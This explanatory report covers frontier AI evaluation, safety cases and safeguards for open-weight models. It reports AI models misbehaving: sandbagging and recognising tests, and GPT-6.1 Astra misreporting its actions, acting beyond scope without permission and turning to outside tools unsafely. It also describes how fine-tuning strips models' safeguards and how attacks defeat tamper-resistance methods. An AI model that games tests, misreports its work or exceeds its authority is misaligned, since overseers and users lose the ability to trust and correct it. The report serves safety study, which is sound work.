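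AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI also tried to predict how often a new model would fail after launch by analysing about 1.3 million past conversations with identifying details removed. The predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted one failure in 1,000 conversations, the actual rate would be between one in 1,500 and one in 670 about half the time. This is impressive accuracy for common failures, but the method helps less with very rare ones. Even if a failure never appeared in 1.3 million conversations, its true rate could still be about two per million.

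### Abilities that a test misses

A test shows the minimum a model can do, and the model may be able to do much better. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability by writing better prompts, giving it tools or training it further. According to Coefficient Giving, *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* found that fine-tuning raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, whereas improvements to the software around the model made no statistically significant difference. Changing that software did help OpenAI's o1-preview significantly, so testers can't rely on a single method. If fine-tuning had the same effect in the hacking example, the model would solve about 13 of the 40 problems instead of 3, and few people would consider it obviously safe to release.

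Weak elicitation can be an honest mistake by testers with limited time, but it can also suit a developer that wants a low score. A result therefore means little unless the developer reports how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities, including how many attempts the model had at each problem and how much computing power it could use.

People also keep finding ways to improve a model after its release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) is the standard account of this problem. It surveys techniques such as better prompting, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers, and estimates how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning a model to use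 them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A developer can respond by leaving a margin between what a model can do today and what would be dangerous, and by repeating its tests when a better technique appears. But nobody has established how wide the margin should be, and Coefficient Giving lists as an open question which advances should trigger a new test of a model already in use. A developer that offers its model through an API can still correct a problem it discovers late, but if it publishes the weights, its original test has to cover every improvement that anyone will ever make.

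Some models can recognise a test, which makes reassuring results weaker evidence than worrying ones. In a test of conduct, a model that recognises the situation will probably behave better than it would in real use, so a bad result is more believable than a good one. In a test of dangerous ability, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score is less believable than a high one.

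Researchers have studied sandbagging by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password, and fine-tuning often does so efficiently. This is encouraging, but the researchers created the hidden ability themselves and knew what to look for. Coefficient Giving still treats it as an open question whether fine-tuning reliably solves the problem. Models may also find more realistic tests harder to recognise. According to AI Brief, OpenAI claims that its method based on real conversations made models less likely to notice they were being tested.

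### Are evaluations on track?

Coefficient Giving's case for funding better tests starts from disagreement among experts. Some expect AI agents to outperform professionals at almost every task soon, while others expect a modest effect in a few areas. "If-then" commitments offer a compromise, in which a developer promises to take some action, such as pausing, if its models reach a certain capability. Sceptics can agree to this because they expect the condition never to be met, and people who are worried can agree because they expect that it will be. But the compromise works only if both groups accept the way the capability is measured, and Coefficient Giving thinks evaluations are not on track to provide a measurement they would both accept.

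It gives three reasons. Existing tests are too easy or cover too few of the serious risks to show convincingly that a model is dangerous. The science behind them is immature, so testers can describe how a model performs now but struggle to predict what it or its successor will do later. Outside evaluators also lack the access they need, and tighter security will make this worse.

The complaint that tests are too easy has mostly proved correct. When FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, first appeared, the leading models solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI then reported 25% for o3, although it ran the test itself, had access to the problems and let the model use much more computing power. Coefficient Giving also named Cybench as a challenging test, but it too has since become too easy.

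Still, companies have recognised some dangerous models without such tests. Evidence like Mythos Preview's discoveries in real software and Astra's attack on a real browser can show that a risk exists. But by the time a model can break into a real browser, its developer has already built it, and staff may already be using it. Coefficient Giving's criticism is strongest when a developer needs advance warning or wants to show that a model is not dangerous.

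Harder tests would help, but they also carry risks. A test that convincingly shows the ability to cause a catastrophe has to come close to the dangerous activity, and a published score can become a target for developers to beat. Coefficient Giving asks for guidance on avoiding this and on handling test material that governments may classify as secret.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, by which it means that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case gives this explanation for a specific use in a specific setting, because the same model may be acceptable in an isolated laboratory but unacceptable with access to a bank's computers.

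*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system will behave well even though it could do harm, or that AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe. Capability evaluations mainly support the argument from inability, which stops working as models improve. After OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical hacking ability, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to do serious damage. It needed evidence about controls and the model's conduct, and the tests for these are newer.

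A short invented case shows how the parts fit together. A company wants to offer a coding agent to a group of vetted businesses.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the first million sessions, no more than 200 will include a serious unauthorised action that the company fails to catch |
| Setting | Vetted businesses use the agent through an API, on copies of their code and without access to live systems |
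| Argument | The agent seldom takes such actions, and a separate monitoring system catches most of those it does take |
| Evidence | The agent took no such action in 3,000 simulated sessions, and the monitor caught 95 of 100 examples that staff had planted |
| Weakest premise | The simulated sessions resemble what customers will do |

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1,000 unauthorised actions in a million sessions, at 95% confidence. The monitor missed 5 of 100, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, also at 95% confidence. Together these limits imply up to about 100 uncaught actions, half of what the claim permits, and we can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

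The margin depends on the weakest premise. If real customers give the agent longer or stranger tasks and the failure rate is three times the limit from the simulation, about 300 actions get past the monitor and the claim is false. The planted examples may also be easier to catch than real misconduct. Instead of rejecting the release, a reviewer who sees this could ask for longer simulations, or let the company start with 10,000 sessions and have people check a random sample of them, including sessions in which the monitor found nothing. Somebody still has to justify 200 as an acceptable number, because the calculation doesn't establish that.

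### OpenAI's proposal for training

Safety cases usually concern a finished system, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying them earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

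The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes some of the operational rules:

- Several senior people review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account.
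- If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- Staff can trace where the company has used a model that turns out to be misaligned, for example to produce training data or to grade other models.

The individual veto is a strong rule in principle because a worried reviewer does not have to persuade a majority. It is harder to know whether anyone would use it to stop a very expensive training run. The last rule addresses the danger that a flawed model can pass its faults on to its successors, which tests of a single model would miss.

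By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said that its new requirements slowed releases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The evidence required depends on the stage. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more people and systems, the company relies more on the model's conduct and on controls built into the product. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

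OpenAI also tests how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes this in its reasoning. In a safety case, such a test would support the premise that a monitor catches misconduct. OpenAI's description of who decides is less specific. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and a board committee oversees them, but this leaves it unclear which models must go to either body.

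### When the developer writes its own case

One objection to safety cases is that a company with billions of dollars at stake will write a persuasive case for whatever it already wants to do. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about tests, since developers have an incentive to play down their models' risks. A safety case could also make matters worse, because a long technical document can make a weak decision look careful.

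The developer nevertheless has to do much of the writing, because it knows how it trained the model, what failed and which safeguards exist. A written case is easier to challenge than a press release. In the coding example, a critic can dispute the simulated sessions, recalculate the failures and show which step of the argument is wrong. Critics can find poor reasoning this way much more easily than missing evidence. A company that runs ten tests and reports only the best two can produce a case with no visible fault. Requiring the company to set its tests and pass marks in advance and report every run would help.

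Reviewers also need a veto, but everyone who has one under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for legislation that would bind his own firm and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would under the plan assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step.

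thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of these assessments but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic already maintains one framework for California's law alongside its own policy. He has a point. A legal duty to submit a document mostly guarantees a document. But he also says that the existing risk reports have revealed embarrassing and alarming facts about the companies that wrote them, so even self-written documents can give outsiders something to work with. A safety case from a developer is best treated as a claim for others to test, and it should carry little weight as assurance until they have done so.

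### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published its training guidelines, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model failed to stay within scope. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said another was that the model did not report its work to users well enough.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a fuller account from the *Wall Street Journal*. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. It was more deceptive, in that it sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

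OpenAI had already released a model with Critical hacking ability, and the objection to the new one was about its conduct, so no capability threshold would have produced this decision. Two premises of a safety case failed together, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority or report honestly on what it had done. When an agent exceeds its authority, the user needs an honest report to notice and repair the damage. The result is fairly trustworthy, because a model that recognised the tests would probably have behaved better in them.

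Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within scope and avoiding "laziness", its tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a test that counts only completed tasks would have favoured it, even where it completed them by doing things nobody had allowed. A developer has to read the results on laziness and scope together, because training an agent to persist can also train it to exceed its scope.

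The statement to CBS News included no scores and no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping the release, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. The case shows that a failed test of conduct can stop a release, but not that it would if a rival were ahead and the company had nothing else to sell.

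The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results harder to interpret than the bad results that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI would need evidence from real use, or from tests the model can't distinguish from real use, to show that the model's behaviour had improved as much as its scores.

### Anthropic's delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced several delays at once, and some press reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats six weeks as the delay to a release. In fact the six weeks apply to pretraining, the initial stage of building a model, as both WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* make clear. Anthropic had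 made three separate decisions:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- It held back full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

The pause in releases comes closest to an ordinary decision based on a test, because Anthropic found that the classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. The case for releasing Claude Fable 5 had relied on such classifiers, so a weakness in them removes a central premise. The passage Johnson quotes gives neither the standard nor the classifiers' results. According to Scripps News, Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

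A capability evaluation can't justify Anthropic's delay to pretraining, because the model does not exist yet. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standards it requires before training. Mathur reports that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those fixes show effort and an alarming starting point, but a safety case would need an estimate of how many serious flaws remain.

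Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. This at least gives evaluators a fixed period to find problems before the model influences its successors. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests and some red-teaming, but far too short for an uplift trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic could publish a short safety case before training starts, stating the claim it needs to support, the evidence it would accept and the premise it trusts least. Without one, if training begins in January, outsiders will have no way to tell whether the safeguards improved enough or the company decided it had waited long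 enough.

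## Safeguards for models whose weights are published

A safety case for a hosted model can rely on controls that the developer operates. In the invented coding agent example, the company relied on a monitoring system to catch most unauthorised actions. If it published the weights, users could run the agent without the monitor. Up to 1,000 serious unauthorised actions in a million sessions could then go uncaught, five times the limit in the company's claim.

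Most other safeguards on hosted models fail in the same way once the weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can supply a filter with the weights, but anyone who has the files can switch it off. The developer also cannot check who is using the model, see what they ask or cut them off. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

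The remaining safeguards are those the developer has built into the weights, and users can change those too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### What counts as durable

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) defines a durable safeguard as one that can't be removed by modifying the weights, or is significantly harder than usual to remove that way. The paper separates two problems that "durability" can cover. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users, such as a hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on patient records. Worst-case security concerns an adversary who persistently tries to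 remove the safeguard.

A safeguard that survives nearly all ordinary fine-tuning is useful to the hospital even if an expert can defeat it. But a safeguard meant for worst-case security fails if even one method defeats it.

Qi and colleagues want developers to make claims about their safeguards like those made for household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can judge whether that is long enough for help to arrive, even though the rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe. A developer could similarly state which kinds of modification a safeguard resists, and up to what amount of data and computing power.

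Unlike a burglar, who has to open each safe separately, someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the modified model for everyone to use. If the first attacker has to spend $100,000, the second may spend nothing. Durable safeguards therefore protect less than the cost of a single attack suggests, unless people who defeat them keep the result to themselves.

### Removing knowledge or never teaching it

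Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge intact. Researchers who want a more durable safeguard mostly try to build models that lack the knowledge. They often test for this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that somebody making a weapon would also need, but they are not dangerous themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing.

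One approach is unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to process hazardous text badly. A common method pushes the model's internal representation of such text (the numbers the model converts it into) towards random noise, while training on other text preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Unlearning works fairly well against someone who only asks the model questions, but much less well against someone who can fine-tune it.

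Tamper-resistance training tries to fix this by preparing the model for the attack. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works like this:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method.
2. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on hazardous material. A step is one small update to the weights.
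3. The developer measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain about hazardous text.
4. The same adjustment penalises any loss of ability on harmless text.
5. The developer repeats this for 750 rounds, drawing on a variety of simulated attacks.

The training therefore minimises a sum of two quantities:

a × (hazardous ability after a simulated attack) + b × (ordinary ability lost)

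For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long, against a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The table shows their results for biology, including results for RMU, an ordinary unlearning method.

| Version of the model | General knowledge | Biology questions in WMDP, before attack | The same questions, average after attack |
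|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Unlearning alone looked almost as good as TAR until it was tested against attacks. But TAR also reduced general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That is a large loss for a developer whose users can choose another model.

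RepNoise (representation noising), from Rosati and colleagues, has a similar aim but covers harmful questions in general. It pushes the model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards noise at every layer. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The third approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In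 the milder version, a classifier picked out some of the harmless ones to keep in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood. They also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated text. Circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text, quickly stopped working after the same fine-tuning. Filtering may therefore be a good answer to the hospital's problem even if it doesn't stop every attacker.

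O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is modest in absolute terms. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think a shortage of good data could hinder attackers more than a shortage of computing power, since even the fairly harmless WMDP materials cost over $200,000 to make. This is plausible as long as nobody publishes a suitable collection.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. An attacker who already has the right passages gains less from the model, though the model may still help to find, combine and explain them.

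### Running the attack five times

Qi and colleagues tested the public versions of TAR and RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that the two teams had claimed their defences could resist. For RepNoise, they used the original code, data and configuration, but shuffled the training examples, which the original evaluation had kept in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In two of the three settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence.

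They repeated three of the TAR team's attacks in the same way. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on the biology questions to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. The results that the two teams had originally reported also fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything, but a single run had not shown how much the outcome depended on chance.

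Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs. A researcher who tries it once has a 70% chance of concluding that the defence held. An attacker who tries it five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once. Because the attacker has the weights and can try as often as the computing budget allows, researchers testing worst-case security should report the most successful attack rather than the average.

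An average can also hide a failure when few of the attacks tested are of the kind that works. An earlier version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, and 20 of those against the biology safeguard were variations on the same basic method. TAR's developers acknowledged that one kind of attack largely defeated it, but only two of the 28 were of that kind. To use invented numbers, if 26 attacks left a model scoring 27% and two raised its score to 65%, the average would be below 30%. A reader would think the model still had almost no knowledge of the subject, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

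Qi and colleagues also varied other details.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| A standard training program replaced the original teams' own | Attacks on both defences became more reliable |
| The questions to an early version of TAR appeared in the model's usual chat format | Its score rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning |
| The fine-tuning data for RepNoise contained only a few harmless examples | The model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions |
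| The fine-tuning data for TAR contained only material that it was supposed to remember | The model largely regained the knowledge it was supposed to have lost |

The last two results are the strongest evidence that unlearning doesn't remove knowledge. Harmless examples can't teach a model hazardous facts, so if those facts come back, the model must have had them all along. The result from the chat format is weaker evidence than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could score 45% without knowing much biology. Scores above 60% are harder to explain this way.

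TAR's designers found in their experiments that an older training objective disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, so they chose a measure of uncertainty instead, in the hope of disrupting the whole attack. Qi and colleagues concluded that TAR's success might still depend on instability in the first few steps, which a competent attacker can work around.

They also found side effects. TAR's developers had judged the loss of ordinary ability mainly by a broad test of knowledge, where the public model's score fell from about 66% to 55%. On school mathematics problems, its score fell from 74% to 5%. The model often produced nonsense, even in answer to questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with 19% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 4% before the treatment. A developer who adopted TAR to restrict knowledge of biological weapons could have ended up with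 a much less useful model that was also less safe in other respects.

TAR's developers have since corrected a fault in the training data and narrowed their claims. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, they claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. In a later version, which cites Qi and colleagues' critique, they claim hundreds of steps and describe mixed results against some kinds of attack. The later claim is closer to a TL-15 rating. Qi and colleagues say that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and that their critique is mainly about how hard the methods are to test.

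Peter Henderson, one of the senior researchers on the critique, acknowledges support in the paper from CSET's Foundational Research Grants programme. The paper appeared in December 2024, about two months after CSET was due to choose the winners of its call on release decisions, so some of the work probably began before any award from that call. Henderson had helped to develop the older training objective that TAR was meant to improve on, so he was not hostile to the idea of durable safeguards.

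Outsiders have not yet re-examined *Deep Ignorance* as publicly. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model and reported the average result, whereas Qi and colleagues would want the worst case. O'Brien's team admits that other attacks may well do better. Their result still deserves more confidence than TAR's because it has a simple explanation: a model that never learned a fact has nothing to recover. But their models were small, and they stopped training them once the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. It is still unknown whether filtering works on a frontier model.

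### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

A developer can avoid relying on the durability of its safeguards by removing them itself and measuring how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build an equivalent one, and they modified gpt-oss as that attacker would.

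Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because they judged that the model was not close to the "High" threshold and that further fine-tuning would do little to change that.

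They used OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High, as a reference point for total risk. To estimate marginal risk, they used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download.

The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. A company that tested only the released version would have learned little about the danger from this test. But the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. In tests with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological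 risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

The extra training barely helped with hacking. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model usually failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a good idea too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

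OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to existing biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do. According to the study, this conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The evidence supports it reasonably well for a model of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Their estimate of total risk is more likely to be too low than too high, because they used fairly simple tools and limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

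The study gives much less guidance on what to do after a bad result. If the altered model had matched a system rated High, OpenAI could have withheld the weights, or published them and relied on society's other defences against biological and cyber threats. It could not have used filters or account checks. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High, and say that safe releases would then probably need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. They also warn that a drifting baseline could take open models past High in small steps.

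### A tool for measuring the gap

Few developers have OpenAI's training system or a million dollars to spend on attacking their own model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper version of the same idea. They work at the research organisation FAR.AI, and their free software removes a model's safeguards and compares its dangerous ability before and afterwards. They multiply two scores:

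effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model answers

The "safety gap" is how much removing a model's safeguards increases the product of its accuracy and the share of dangerous requests it answers. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Most models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place, but some answered up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. If removal raised the share from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap would be about 0.5 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

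Removing the safeguards barely reduced what the models knew, so larger models were more dangerous than smaller ones once their safeguards were gone. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer that tests its models only with safeguards in place could therefore see consistently low scores over several generations while the danger grows. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

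The score is rough. It multiplies accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by willingness to answer a separate set of dangerous ones, so it doesn't show whether the dangerous answers were any good. A model with no relevant knowledge that never refused would score 0.25 by guessing. The toolkit also measures a model's existing knowledge more than what an attacker could add, whereas Wallace and colleagues trained their model to become more dangerous. A small developer could use the toolkit as a first check, but a low score should not by itself justify publishing a frontier model.

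### The state of the field in 2026

Researchers had used such different attacks and tests that their defences were hard to compare. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) proposes a common benchmark. It fine-tunes each model on hazardous material for 500 steps and tests it every 100 steps. Each time, it multiplies the model's error rate on the WMDP biology questions by its accuracy on general questions. The final score summarises this product over the whole attack, so a model whose safeguards last 400 steps scores higher than one whose safeguards fail after 50.

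The model with TAR ranked last of the eleven tested, with a score of 0.145. Under attack, it still lacked knowledge of hazardous biology but lost most of its general ability, as Qi and colleagues had found using other methods. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model ranked first, with 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering.

That ranking is a reason for caution about both the benchmark and the defences. A model with general accuracy of 70% that guessed at random on the hazardous questions throughout would score about 0.53 (0.75 × 0.70), and no model came near this. The best defended model scored 0.321, and a similar model without a defence scored 0.316. With only 100 questions in each test, a difference of 0.005 could easily be chance. Dahlgren and Muhamed did not include the models from *Deep Ignorance*, so the most promising method has no score on their benchmark.

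Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing what people do with them afterwards. The group of 22 includes Henderson and Dan Hendrycks, who helped to create TAR. They agree that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome.

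Filtering has had the best results of any approach so far, but it was disappointing for gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data it used to train the model, which still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without this filtering. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, and complain that companies rarely publish how much they removed. Much of the difference in results may come from the method. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely, while OpenAI removed only about half of some data, and a model can still learn a fact from half as many documents.

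The evidence also suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies, such as a willingness to be rude or to comply with harmful requests. A developer can remove much of virology from a general assistant and still have a product most customers want. Hacking could be especially difficult to filter out, because offensive hacking uses much the same knowledge as writing and defending software, which many customers are paying for. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

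Estimates put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the estimates still hold, and apply to hacking as well as to general ability, a developer could have an open-weight model as skilled at hacking as Astra ready to publish between March and September 2027. OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's most advanced hacking features, but the developer of an open-weight model could not do this after publishing the weights. No one has yet demonstrated a durable safeguard against hacking that leaves a model good at ordinary programming.

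## Access for outside evaluators

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can examine the model. Outsiders need the developer's permission to examine a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, and the developer decides what to show them. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model even if they only typed questions into it for a week. The value of such a test depends on what the experts could see, and its effect on the release depends on when they saw it and whether anyone had to act on their findings.

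### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests to a model and study its answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights and the numbers it computes while handling a request, and can fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access is information about how the company built the model and uses it, including code, training data, documents and internal test results. Grey-box access is a broad category between black-box and white-box, in which the evaluator can see some of the model's internals.

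| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model answer these harmful requests? Can it solve these problems? | Does a refusal come from the model or from a filter? Are there failures that nobody thought to test for? |
| White-box | Does the model have abilities it doesn't normally show? What inside it produces a failure? | Which training data or decision caused the failure? |
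| Outside-the-box | Had the model already seen the test questions? What did the company's own tests find? | Does the model behave as the documents describe? |

Black-box testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular sequence of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such sequences, and an evaluator trying a million every second would need about four years to test them all. With white-box access, the evaluator can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the model's behaviour and make the changes that push it towards a failure. This search can still miss failures, but Casper and colleagues find such methods more efficient than guessing and more reliable for finding unusual failures.

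Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request about hacking, the refusal may come from the model or from the classifiers around it. A safety case that relies on both requires evidence of how well each works alone.

Three of the researchers who made this argument worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from better access. Developers also have an interest in how much access evaluators get. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

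Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to learn what researchers do, and divided access into five categories in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*.

- Sampling means getting answers from the model automatically and in bulk. It is more informative if the evaluator also sees the probability of each possible next token. If a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 times, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. The probabilities would show it in one.
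- Fine-tuning shows what other people could train the model to do.
- Inspecting means reading the model's internals, which may reveal how it arrives at an answer.
- Modifying means changing the internals, which tests whether a suspected mechanism really causes the behaviour.
- "Meta" access covers training data, earlier snapshots and related models of different sizes. It helps to explain why a model has an ability and how that ability developed.

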